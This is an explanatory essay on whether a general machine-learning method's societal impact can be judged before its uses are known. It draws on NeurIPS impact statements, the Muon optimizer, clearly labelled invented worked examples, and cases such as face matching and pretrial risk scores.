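# Whether the Societal Impact of a Machine-Learning Method Can Be Assessed Before Its Use Is Known

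## Methods, applications and the request to state consequences

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Much of the research develops general methods that other people later use for purposes the researchers did not choose. Since 2020, some of the field's conferences have asked authors to describe how their work may affect society. Some authors have replied that the effects depend on what people use the work for, and that they can say little before anyone has a use in mind. Developers and regulators now have much the same argument about AI models that companies offer for almost any task.

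### From an optimizer to a benefits office

Suppose a researcher invents a better optimizer. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a computer runs examples through the network, scores the output with a loss function (a formula that measures error) and calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight moved a little. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to change the weights at each step. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, AdamW was the default optimizer for nearly a decade, and a newer one, Muon, is its first serious challenger.

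Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced that challenger for the inner layers of a network. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each matrix of weights. Any such matrix M factors as UΣVᵀ, where the entries of Σ give the average's strength in each of its directions, and usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which evens the strengths out, and then moves the weights by a small multiple of the result:

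W ← W − η·UVᵀ

Here W is the matrix of weights and η is the step size. No term in the formula refers to what the examples are about, so the arithmetic is the same whether the network is trained to read X-rays or write advertisements. Muon is a *method*, a general procedure for learning from data. Loss functions and network architectures are also methods.

Calling an optimizer "better" is a narrow claim, and it can refer to several measures. Using Muon, Jordan and colleagues cut the record for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 chip. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on pairs of networks with matched starting weights. Given equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairings. By measured training time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, because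 Muon's own calculation is slow and took up over half of the training time in the reference version. Muon was also more sensitive to careless tuning. A reader who learns that an optimizer is "better" therefore still has to ask by what measure and on what task, and none of these measures covers effects on people outside the laboratory.

A method affects people only after somebody runs it on data to produce a trained *model*. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports a trial of Muon alongside AdamW on about 25 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Training was steadier than with AdamW alone, and the developers adopted the combination for their Portuguese language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists much larger adopters: the Chinese company Zhipu AI for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4. Muon has thus been used to train models that differ in language, size and owner.

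The rest of this example is invented. A software firm uses a Portuguese model to build a product that summarises letters from people applying for disability benefit, and a town council buys it. The model now has an *application*, or use case, meaning a specific task (summarising the letters) for specific users (the council's clerks) that affects specific people (the applicants). It also has a *deployment context*, meaning the people, institutions, rules, data and incentives that surround a system in actual use. Two councils could buy identical software and treat their applicants very differently, depending on whether clerks still open the letters behind the summaries, how many cases a day they are expected to handle, and whether an applicant who loses out can appeal to someone who will read the file.

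Researchers call the early part of this chain, research and model building, *upstream*, and the products and uses that others build on it *downstream*. The inventors of the optimizer are furthest upstream and may never hear of the council.

### Why so many papers name no use

*General-purpose* means usable for many applications that the makers did not choose in advance. Muon easily fits this description, but not every method does. For example, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, gives its authors a set of sample papers, including one that presents a loss function designed for the peculiarities of estimating the height of forest canopies.

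The canopy paper illustrates the category that NeurIPS (2026) labels "Use-Inspired", for research on a specific real-world application. The organisers expect most submissions to fall under "General" instead, which would make papers without such an application the norm at this conference. *Segment Anything*, a 2023 paper on a model that picks out the objects in an image, is their leading example of a "General" paper. They remark that it neither motivates nor tests the model by the needs of any real-world use case.

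That is an expectation, not a count, but an older count is consistent with it. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, sorted the 1,898 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2020 by the main subject that authors had chosen. Only 15% came under Applications, against 27% under Algorithms and 17% under Deep Learning. Even 15% is a generous estimate of the share with a definite use, because a third of those papers were in computer vision, a field with uses from factory inspection to policing, and only twelve were in health. However, some papers filed under Algorithms surely had a use in view, so the figure is only a rough guide.

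Researchers usually present a method without tying it to one application because methods are valued for working on many problems. They show this on benchmarks, which are shared datasets that let everyone compare results. CIFAR-10, for example, is used to test image recognition in general, and nobody needs its small pictures sorted into classes for their own sake. Tying an optimizer to benefit letters would narrow its inventors' claim and make the result less informative to other researchers.

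### How conferences came to ask

In 2018, twelve researchers from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed changing what reviewers demand of a computing paper. They published the proposal as a blog post, which Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues reissued as the paper *It's Time to Do Something* (2021). They objected that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work to reviewers and funders but leave out the harms. They compared this to doctors describing what a treatment cures and never mentioning its side effects.

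They proposed that peer reviewers, who already decide what gets published, should require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and to support what they wrote with evidence. As a rough starting threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any harm relevant to the paper that had received significant media coverage. Journals could still publish work that seemed likely to do more harm than good, but grant reviewers should be much stricter with such work because taxpayers would be paying for it.

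Hecht and colleagues began their list of expected objections with the claim that nobody can predict every use of a technology, so authors need not discuss impacts at all. They replied that authors already reason under this uncertainty whenever they promise benefits, and might as well do it rigorously. They added that people can predict many uses, and gave the example of self-driving cars, whose potential to disrupt the job market was obvious many years ahead.

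Neither answer settles the case of the optimizer. An author who promises only faster training has made no claim about society that needs balancing. The proposal's examples of self-driving cars, social media and the sharing economy all have known uses. It also lists one method, generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images and sound, but that kind of output already narrows the likely uses. The examples closest to the optimizer are data storage and graphics processors, which are among the most general technologies. The proposal argues that cheap storage and fast computation have encouraged companies to collect everything they can about their users and keep it indefinitely, so researchers who improve either should discuss privacy. This argument is based on what a technology makes cheap and doesn't require a particular application.

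Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) describes the long and combative online discussion that followed the proposal and reports the views of several researchers. Opponents said they could not predict whether someone would misuse their work, or prevent it. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student whose research helped computers follow a person from one camera feed to another, said: "We cannot control them." Joseph Redmon, who worked on a widely applicable vision algorithm, came to the opposite view after a member of the military approached Redmon at a conference, enthusiastic about using the algorithm on drone footage. Redmon then added to a paper a note about researchers' duty to consider harm. In this case, the researcher learned of a possible application while the research was still going on.

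NeurIPS turned the idea into a rule in early 2020. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. A passage in a research paper on the work's possible consequences for society is called an *impact statement*, or broader impact statement. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that university review boards look mainly at harm to the people involved in a study, and do so before the study begins. NeurIPS instead wanted authors to consider what others might do with the finished work.

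The policy divided opinion at once. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that it would trivialise important issues, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact...* (2020). Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute welcomed it because industry takes up AI research so fast that authors ought to think early about how others will use it. Muon is an example of such fast adoption, since developers of large commercial models adopted it within about two years, but an author cannot tell from the speed of adoption alone what the adopters will do.

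The organisers also published a page of answers to authors' questions, which said that authors could write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical" or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen" (NeurIPS, 2020). About one accepted paper in ten opted out in this or a similar way.

This exemption covered two different cases. A proof about an idealised learning problem may have no foreseeable application because it is far from any practical use, whereas an optimizer has so many possible uses that no particular one is foreseeable. The organisers had also asked in the call that papers on algorithms at least illustrate how the algorithm might eventually become a machine-learning application. Researchers submitting an optimizer paper were therefore expected to sketch a use as a mark of good research, but could then decline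 to discuss consequences because no particular use was in view.

Reviewers were to check that the impact statement was adequate, but the organisers ruled out rejecting a paper on that basis alone. Ethical review was separate and involved few papers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 went to a panel of ethics advisers, and that the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

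The stand-alone section lasted one year. In March 2021 the next organisers replaced it with a checklist that also covers limitations, reproducibility and research ethics. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reported that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impacts. One question on the checklist was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts; it no longer covered positive ones. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, or "n/a" where a question did not apply. The organisers suggested topics including disinformation, surveillance, fairness and the environmental effects of training huge models. Discussion of harms now had to fit within the paper's page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. The checklist is still mandatory (NeurIPS, 2026).

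### "It depends on the use"

The 2020 statements are a public record of how researchers think about the consequences of their work when required to write about them. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 and categorized the themes. They found that some authors described the outcomes of their work as hard to discuss because those outcomes depend on the use case.

An author who writes that everything depends on the use concedes that there will be consequences, perhaps large ones, and holds only that nobody can yet tell which. This differs from the replies that the organisers had offered. Answering "not applicable" means claiming that the question does not arise, and the sentence the conference suggested for theoretical papers, that the work has no foreseeable societal consequence, is a prediction that could prove false. It also differs from the view of some respondents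 in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), a survey of 2020 authors, that their theoretical work was very far from any practical application, which the inventors of Muon could not have maintained for long.

The reply seems sensible for an optimizer. Muon can train a model that helps a clerk understand a confused letter or one that helps a council refuse claims faster, and nothing in its update rule favours either use. But the reply is both a description of how methods come to affect people and a reason for saying almost nothing about consequences. The description could be accurate and still be a poor reason, since a doctor who cannot say how a drug will affect one patient may know a good deal about its usual side effects. The questions are therefore whether the reply is true and, if so, what it excuses an author from doing.

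## The argument that impact depends on the application, step by step

*Orth-Dion* (2026) presents an optimizer for training runs that use many machines. The researchers answered "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist question about societal impacts. They relied almost solely on the argument that impact depends on the application, writing that any impact is "mediated entirely by the downstream models" that people may train more efficiently with the optimizer, and is not specific to this method.

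The reason given, that the work's effects pass through other people's models, does not support the answer "N/A". Under the checklist's guidance, which *MOBO-CAPS* (2026) reproduces, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, but an impact that reaches people through somebody else's model is still an impact. Getting from that reason to "we have nothing to report" takes several steps, some much weaker than others.

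### Three claims of different strength

People who say that impact depends on the application may mean any of three things. The *weak claim* is that a method's effects differ from one application to another. The *middle claim* is that nobody can determine a method's net effect (its benefits minus its harms over all uses) before its applications are known. The *strong claim* is that nobody can say anything useful about a method's effects before its applications are known, so authors need not try.

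A paper can accept the weak claim and still discuss possible impacts. *MOBO-CAPS* is about Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding good settings when each trial is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment. It calls the possible harms "application-dependent", but it answers "Yes" to the question and says that someone could use the method to pursue an objective with harmful consequences. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) similarly describes the possible harms as indirect and dependent on downstream uses, and it lists better use of data in science and engineering as a possible benefit. Neither paper judges whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

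The middle claim can also be true without the strong one. A town planner may not know whether a new road will leave the town better off overall, but still know that it will bring lorries past the school. Parents would want to hear about the lorries even without an overall verdict. An author could therefore use the middle claim to justify leaving out the verdict, but would need the strong claim to justify leaving out the whole statement.

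### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A method affects people only through its uses.
2. Uses differ in how large their effects are, and in whether those effects are good or bad.
3. When researchers publish a method, they do not know the mix of uses, meaning how much of each use there will be.
4. So they do not know the method's net effect.
5. So they have nothing useful to state about its effects.

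Lines 1 and 2 together give the weak claim. Line 4 is the middle claim and line 5 is the strong claim.

Line 1 is plausible for an optimizer, since an update rule affects no one if nobody runs it. "Use" must be read broadly enough to include the training run, which consumes electricity whatever the finished model is for. Line 1 doesn't require tools to be neutral, because a method could affect people only through its uses and still suit some uses far better than others. Line 2 needs little defence for a method this general, as the example of the council and its benefit letters showed.

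Some people who have thought about the problem support line 3. Prunkl and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to foresee the downstream uses of AI research, especially when one technique suits many applications. *That's important, but* (2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American institutions, 18 of whom recalled unintended consequences of their own work after testing or release. One who works on language found it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" without seeing a system in the real world. However, none of the 20 looked for such consequences unless a form or an incident prompted them, so their sense of the difficulty comes from limited practice. All of them had also built systems, so they were closer to applications than the inventor of an optimizer is.

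Line 3 could mean that an author knows the likely uses but not their proportions, or that the author doesn't know what the uses are. Nobody can predict every use, which was the first objection Hecht and colleagues expected, but an author may still be able to list several. Prunkl and colleagues stress the difficulty, but they consider AI researchers well placed to anticipate potential applications of their work and the technical risks that come with them. How often such anticipation succeeds is an empirical question. Not knowing the proportions is enough to support the middle claim, but the strong claim needs something closer to not knowing the uses themselves.

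The step from line 3 to line 4 also needs the premise that some plausible mixes are good on balance and others bad. If they were all good or all bad, an author could tell whether the method would do more good than harm without knowing the proportions.

The largest gap is between lines 4 and 5. Line 5 follows only with an added premise, such as "only the net total of a method's effects is useful to state", which is hard to believe. Hecht and colleagues expected authors and reviewers to disagree about net effects, but replied that in many cases their proposal did not require agreement, "just that impacts be listed". The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about potential positive and negative impacts, but doesn't require authors to subtract one from the other.

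The strong claim would be better supported by the premise that, for a sufficiently general method, any list of possible harms will be the same as for every other method, and so will help nobody. *Orth-Dion* hints at this when it describes its impact as not specific to the method. The worry is reasonable, since the harm that *MOBO-CAPS* names, the pursuit of a bad objective, is possible with nearly any optimization technique. But this premise is about particular methods, and lines 1 to 4 don't establish it for any of them. It is false wherever a method makes some uses easier than others. For instance, a technique that learns from very few examples will help most with tasks for which examples are scarce, and an author could say so without having an application in mind.

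### Adding up the uses

A formula makes the middle claim more exact. Let m be a method and let a stand for an application. The method's net effect is

V(m) = Σ over uses a of [n₁(a)·v₁(a) − n₀(a)·v₀(a)]

Here n is the amount of a use and v is the effect of each instance, positive for good and negative for bad. The subscript 1 marks the world with the method and 0 the world without it. For each use, we multiply amount by effect in each world, then subtract the result without the method from the result with it. V(m) is the sum of these differences, so it is positive if the world is better with the method.

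The following figures are invented. Suppose a method makes possible three uses that would not exist without it. Then n₀ is zero for each use, and so is the second product, so the average effect per use is the sum of each use's share multiplied by its effect.

| Use (all figures invented) | Effect per use | Share in first mix | Contribution | Share in second mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
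| Drafting routine letters | +1 | 90% | +0.9 | 90% | +0.9 |
| Spotting a disease early | +20 | 8% | +1.6 | 5% | +1.0 |
| Defrauding someone | −50 | 2% | −1.0 | 5% | −2.5 |
| Average per use | | | **+1.5** | | **−0.6** |

The two mixes differ in only three of every hundred uses, but the method is beneficial under the first and harmful under the second. An author who can't tell which mix will occur therefore doesn't know the sign of V, which is the argument's middle claim.

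That author still knows that fraud accounts for all the harm in both mixes, and can work out how much fraud would change the verdict. If routine letters stay at 90% and h is the share of fraud, the average is 0.9 + 20(0.1 − h) − 50h, or 2.9 − 70h. This falls to zero when h is about 4.1%, or roughly one use in 24. The author can now say "this is good unless fraud exceeds about 4% of use" instead of "we cannot know whether this is good or bad", and other people can watch the level of fraud.

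Some decisions don't require knowing the total. Suppose a safeguard would halve the damage of each fraud, to −25, without affecting the other uses. The average would rise from +1.5 to +2.0 in the first mix and from −0.6 to +0.65 in the second. Because the safeguard helps in both mixes, a developer can adopt it without knowing which one to expect. In this example, the middle claim is true and the strong claim is false.

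A small change to the figures shows why the middle claim needs its extra premise. If each fraud counted as only −5, the average would stay positive even if all of the 10% of uses that are not routine letters were fraud (0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4). We would then know the sign of the net effect without knowing the mix. An author may also have grounds for thinking one mix more likely than another. If the first mix has a 75% chance and the second 25%, the original figures give an expected average of about +1.0 per use. This estimate could be wrong, but someone who says that the net effect "cannot be determined" should make clear whether they mean that it is uncertain or that nobody can even estimate it.

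The example favors critics of the strong claim in one respect, because it lists the uses and their effects. An author who never thought of fraud would calculate a positive average for every mix and be badly wrong about the second. The strong claim rests mostly on this kind of ignorance, which calculation cannot remove.

The formula also puts every effect on a single scale, which is rarely possible in real cases. Hecht and colleagues foresaw disputes over how to compare "positive impact apples" with "negative impact oranges". A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the first mix, the method counts as beneficial even though two in every hundred uses defraud somebody. This is another reason to doubt that only the net effect is worth reporting.

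### When the uses already exist

An optimizer seldom creates a use from nothing. People trained networks before Muon and would have continued without it, so n₀ is not zero. In that case it helps to rewrite each use's contribution as

(n₁ − n₀)·v₁ + n₀·(v₁ − v₀)

The first part is the effect of the use becoming more or less common, and the second is the effect of the existing use becoming better or worse.

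Suppose, again with invented figures, that people use models trained with an older optimizer to commit a harmful act 1,000 times a year, each with an impact of −50. They then switch to a new optimizer and commit the act just as often. The total impact is still −50,000 a year, but the new optimizer contributes zero, because the same harm would have occurred without it. If the new optimizer instead makes training cheaper, and this raises the number of acts to 1,100, it contributes 100 × −50 = −5,000.

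An optimizer's inventors are therefore right to refuse blame for everything that downstream models do, but that doesn't mean they contribute nothing. *Orth-Dion* itself says that people may train models more efficiently because of the work, and people often do more of something when it takes fewer resources. The phrase "mediated entirely" leaves open whether they will train more models, and for which uses.

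### Four arguments that are easily confused with this one

*A Dynamic Decomposition Strategy for the MOEA/D With Proven Performance Guarantees* (2026) also answers "N/A". Its whole justification is that the work offers a robust alternative to existing general-purpose optimization heuristics, which are practical search procedures that usually work well without a guarantee. This argument lacks a premise, and readers could supply several. The missing premise may be that a general-purpose technique could have any effect, or that people who already have similar techniques will gain little from another.

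One way to tell such arguments apart is to imagine that the author has a complete and accurate forecast of the method's uses. An author who had declined to assess the impact because the applications were unknown could now assess it and would have no excuse left. The other common excuses would still apply, because they do not depend on the uses being unknown.

#### "The work is only theory"

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) does not discuss impacts, and the only reason it gives is that it is "purely a theoretical investigation". *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) predicts no direct impact because it focuses on the theory of an optimization scheme. Both reasons assume that so much further work separates the result from any use that it may never noticeably change what people do. Nearly all the researchers in the interview study similarly described their work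 as an early stage for others to develop, but none could say at what stage someone should start examining the consequences.

A fast algorithm for factoring large numbers would be pure mathematics, but its application would be obvious because much encryption relies on factoring being slow. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) cites research in which mathematicians considered whether they would publish such an algorithm. They typically answered that they would post it online immediately, as was their right. Calling the algorithm "only theory" would be accurate but not reassuring, since it would be very close to use. It would be wrong to say that its impact depends on the application. Muon is also close to use, but it has no particular application.

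#### "The step is too small to matter"

*Bayesian Optimization on Function Spaces via Sparse RKHS Manifolds* (2026) makes two arguments in one sentence. It describes the research as not tied to particular applications, and then foresees no direct impact "beyond that of black-box optimization in general". (Black-box optimization means improving a system that one can test but not see inside.) The second argument amounts to saying that V is close to zero, whereas the middle claim is that nobody knows what V is. Both could be true, if V were small and of unknown sign, but they need different evidence, because a long list of possible uses doesn't show that a method improves little on its predecessors.

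*Understanding the Co-evolutionary Solution Exchange of the MOEA/D* (2026) is a clear test case because it mathematically analyses an existing algorithm. The paper reasons that the algorithm is as potent as before and "only our understanding of the algorithm improved". If nobody acts differently because of the analysis, then n₁ = n₀ and v₁ = v₀ for every use, so V is zero whatever the uses are. But the analysis concludes that the smallest "communication radius", a setting that governs how widely the algorithm shares solutions, already gives the best possible speed-up. Users might well respond by choosing a better setting or running the algorithm more often, and then V would no longer be zero.

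According to NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), real-world impact often emerges from the cumulative progress of many papers, which makes it difficult to attribute to any one of them. If a hundred papers each cut the cost of training by 1%, the cost falls by about 63%, yet every author could truthfully call their contribution minor. Each would have good reason not to claim a large effect, but that wouldn't be a reason to think the line of research as a whole lacks one.

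#### "Someone else would publish it"

This argument is about n₀, the amount of use there would be without the publication. If another group would soon release the same thing, n₀ is nearly as large as n₁.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the test case, the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the trained weights of its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily have done the same. Everyone in this dispute knew which application was at issue, so nobody could say that the effects were unclear until a use appeared. The students argued instead that holding back the weights would not prevent the misuse. One of the researchers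 in *That's important, but* similarly said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

In reply to this argument, Hagendorff says that restraint spreads by imitation, as does disregard for ethical concerns, and that others might publish the work only "with a certain likelihood". For example, if there is an 80% chance that someone else would publish at the same time, a harm of −50 shrinks to an expected −10, not to zero. The same discount applies to benefits, so an author who dismisses the harms in this way should also give up 80% of the credit for the benefits.

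Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would exclude both this argument and the argument from small steps when researchers decide what to publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The change matters because, if five groups are about to publish the same dangerous result, each can correctly calculate from the formula that its own paper makes almost no difference. All five will then publish, even though all of them might have preferred that the result stay private. This field-wide question is meant for deciding what to publish, however, and an author who wants to describe the effect of a single paper still has to estimate n₀.

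#### Dual use

Knowledge or technology is *dual-use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Hagendorff calls machine learning "in most cases a general purpose or dual-use technology", but the two terms differ, because knowledge with a narrow application can also be dual-use. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The method has one application, opening locks that share a master key, but knowing it can help building owners recognize the risk as well as help burglars break in. Its net effect may have been hard to predict even though its application was known, because the outcome depended on who would act on the knowledge first. The researcher acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the master-key system.

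An author can report more about a dual-use method because someone can already name a harmful use. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (2026), a paper about searching for useful molecules on a very small budget, names both lower experimental costs and the risk that someone will apply the method to harmful objectives. It does not estimate how often either will happen, but a reader can act on the warning without an estimate.

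*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers bear some initial responsibility for any reasonably foreseeable use of their systems in conflict, even if they neither wanted nor intended it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Developers may be able to discharge this responsibility by taking steps to make the harmful use less likely. On this view, an author who can foresee a harmful use has a duty to respond to it even if the net effect is unknown. The paper concedes that "reasonably foreseeable" is difficult to define precisely. The definition matters most for a method like Muon, because anyone can foresee that some people will misuse a better optimizer, but it is much harder to foresee who they will be or what they will use it for.

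## How the setting changes what the same technique does

A method's effects differ from one application to another, and an author may be able to foresee some causes of this variation but not others. The main causes are how common the target is, how much harm each kind of mistake does, how much the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data, how others act on the output, and whether anyone affected can appeal.

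### One face matcher, a phone and a crowd

A face matcher is a program that compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Suppose that one such program wrongly matches two different people in 1 comparison out of 100,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

On a phone, the program compares the face in front of the camera with a single stored face, the owner's. A stranger who tries once has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the phone, a risk most owners would accept.

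The police could connect the same program to a camera in a railway station and compare each of the 100,000 people who walk past in a day with a list of 1,000 wanted people. A passer-by who is not on the list would go through 1,000 comparisons instead of one. The chance of getting through all of them without a false match is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.99005. The program would therefore wrongly flag about 0.995% of passers-by, or about 995 people a day.

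If 10 people on the list pass the camera and the program flags 9 of them, the police receive about 1,004 alarms, of which under 1% are right. Officers who stopped everyone flagged would stop about 110 innocent people for each wanted one.

The long list is only part of the reason. Wanted people are also rare in this crowd, at 1 in 10,000, a share statisticians call the *base rate*. If the program, camera, list and size of crowd stayed the same but 500 people on the list came through the station on the same day, and the program again caught 90% of them, the police would receive 450 correct alarms and about 990 false ones. About 31% of alarms would then be right.

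The figure of 995 assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match in one does not change the chance of a false match in another. Real comparisons are probably not independent, since someone who resembles one person on the list may resemble several. The expected number of false matches is about 1,000 either way, because the program makes 100 million comparisons. But if the false matches cluster on a few passers-by, fewer people are wrongly flagged, perhaps far fewer.

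The calculation also assumes that the error rate measured on phones would be the same in a station, where the light is worse and people aren't posing for the camera. If the rate there were ten times higher, the program would wrongly flag about 9,500 people.

For half the alarms to be right while still catching 9 people, the police would need a program that raises no more than 9 false alarms, or about one false match in 11 million comparisons. They could get closer to that rate by making the program stricter about what counts as a match, but it would then miss more of the people on the list.

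### What each mistake costs

Even with the same error rates, face recognition would have different consequences on a phone and in a station camera. An owner whose phone fails to recognise them types a passcode, but a wanted person whom the camera fails to recognise walks on. A false match on the phone exposes the owner's messages, while one at the station gets a stranger questioned by the police.

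*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares the effects of errors in hiring and criminal justice. A hiring program that wrongly rejects a résumé ends that candidate's chances, while wrongly accepting one makes a little extra work for the employer at the interview stage. In criminal justice, a program that wrongly labels a defendant as high-risk may help keep that person locked up.

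A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a prediction is true, c the cost of acting on it when it is false, and m the cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)·c is less than p·m, which is the same as

p > c / (c + m)

Suppose that rejecting a suitable job candidate is 10 times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. The employer should then interview anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being suitable. Suppose also that jailing a defendant who would have returned for trial is 10 times as bad as releasing one who will not return. The court should then detain only defendants with more than about a 91% chance of failing to return. If a model gives both a candidate and a defendant a score of 50%, the employer should interview the candidate and the court should release the defendant.

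People in a single setting may also disagree about which errors are worse. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a loan-approval system. Applicants may worry more about undeserved refusals, and lenders about borrowers who will not repay. No cut-off will suit everyone, and the developers have no basis for choosing one until they know whose money and prospects are at stake.

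### Different people, or different data

Developers train and test a model on a sample of people or things, but the model may then be used on a different population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represent Boston well but may be misleading about Indianapolis, or about Boston 30 years later.

ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled images that researchers intended for wide use. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was significantly worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from under-sampled countries, including India and Pakistan.

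A model trained on a perfectly representative sample can still perform badly for part of the population. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. A model will probably be less reliable for the pregnant patients because it has fewer examples to learn from. With invented accuracies of 98% for the other patients and 70% for the pregnant ones, its overall accuracy would be 96.6%. That sounds excellent for a general clinic, but in a maternity clinic the same model would be wrong for three in ten patients.

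The remedy for such a gap can also depend on the setting. In another of their invented examples, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The researcher adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and the results for women improve. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable, but nothing changes. The medical model had lacked examples, while the hiring model had learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, which already disadvantaged women. More ratings of the same kind carried the same bias. Collecting more data on the group for which a model performs worst is a very general technique, but whether it works depends on where the labels came from.

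### Judges, clerks and appeals

Many systems only advise, so their effect depends on the person who receives the advice. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computed risk score. Selbst and colleagues report that judges do not follow these scores consistently. A judge may defer to the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others.

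A fairness guarantee that developers proved about their software may not hold for the final decisions if people can overrule the software. For example, a tool might recommend release for exactly 60% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups. If judges overrule one in ten of those recommendations for one group and three in ten for the other, and otherwise follow the tool, they release 54% of the first group and 42% of the second.

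Organisations also adapt to a new tool in their own ways. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley's research on two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already in a power struggle, and they began to fight over who would run the scanners and interpret the results. People may also adapt when they know a system is scoring them. One widely used risk questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested, and a defendant who realises that the answer could raise their score has a reason to lie.

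An appeal lets people get a mistake corrected after the system and its users have made it. Suppose the two councils with identical benefits software each wrongly refuse 100 people. If one council offers an appeal, and 60 of those people use it and 50 win, 50 people remain wrongly refused there, compared with all 100 at the other council. The council with the appeal also learns that some of its decisions are wrong.

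For pretrial scores, Selbst and colleagues suggest an interpretable model and a formal process in which a defence lawyer can challenge errors in the data or point to the client's circumstances. A method's inventors could make the interpretable model easier to build, but only a court can create the process. The limits of an appeal also depend on the setting. A job applicant who never learns that a program rejected the application cannot challenge the decision, and an appeal cannot restore the lost time to a traveller whom the police wrongly stopped.

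### Why a portable tool can mislead

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything else. General methods depend on this practice, called abstraction. Described this way, predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all the same problem of sorting cases into two classes. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers who try to make machine learning fair still rely on abstraction where it no longer works, because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of the software alone. They describe five resulting mistakes, which they call traps.

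The *portability trap* is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers value reusable code, and some researchers have tried to make fairness reusable too, for example with a "wrapper" that adjusts the outputs of any classifier. Such a wrapper relies on assumptions, perhaps that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, or that two groups are alike in the relevant respect. An assumption that is reasonable for one employer may be false for a court. It may even hold in one court but not another, because local concerns about fairness differ.

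Statistical techniques for moving a model from one setting to another represent the difference between settings as a change in the pattern of the data. Selbst and colleagues consider this too limited to capture changes in social context. A new pattern of data would not reflect, for instance, that defendants in the next county have no right to challenge their scores. To show that the problem is older than machine learning, they cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

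The other four traps are also ways of leaving something out:

- *Framing*: modelling too little of the system, as when developers guarantee fair scores but leave out the judge who acts on them.
- *Formalism*: treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Journalists called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, and its makers called it fair because its accuracy was equal. Mathematics alone cannot say which standard a court should use.
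- *Ripple effect*: overlooking how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. A court with a number for dangerousness may start to neglect rehabilitation, for which it has no number.
- *Solutionism*: never asking whether the problem needs technology. A rule of releasing people charged with non-violent crimes could make many risk scores unnecessary.

The portability trap concerns promises of fair outcomes, so it applies only in part to an optimizer such as Muon. Muon's inventors do nothing wrong by publishing code that works equally well for a court and a hospital. They would fall into the trap if they inferred from faster training that people in both places would be better off. The warning therefore applies to claims of benefit as much as to claims of harm.

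### Where harm enters

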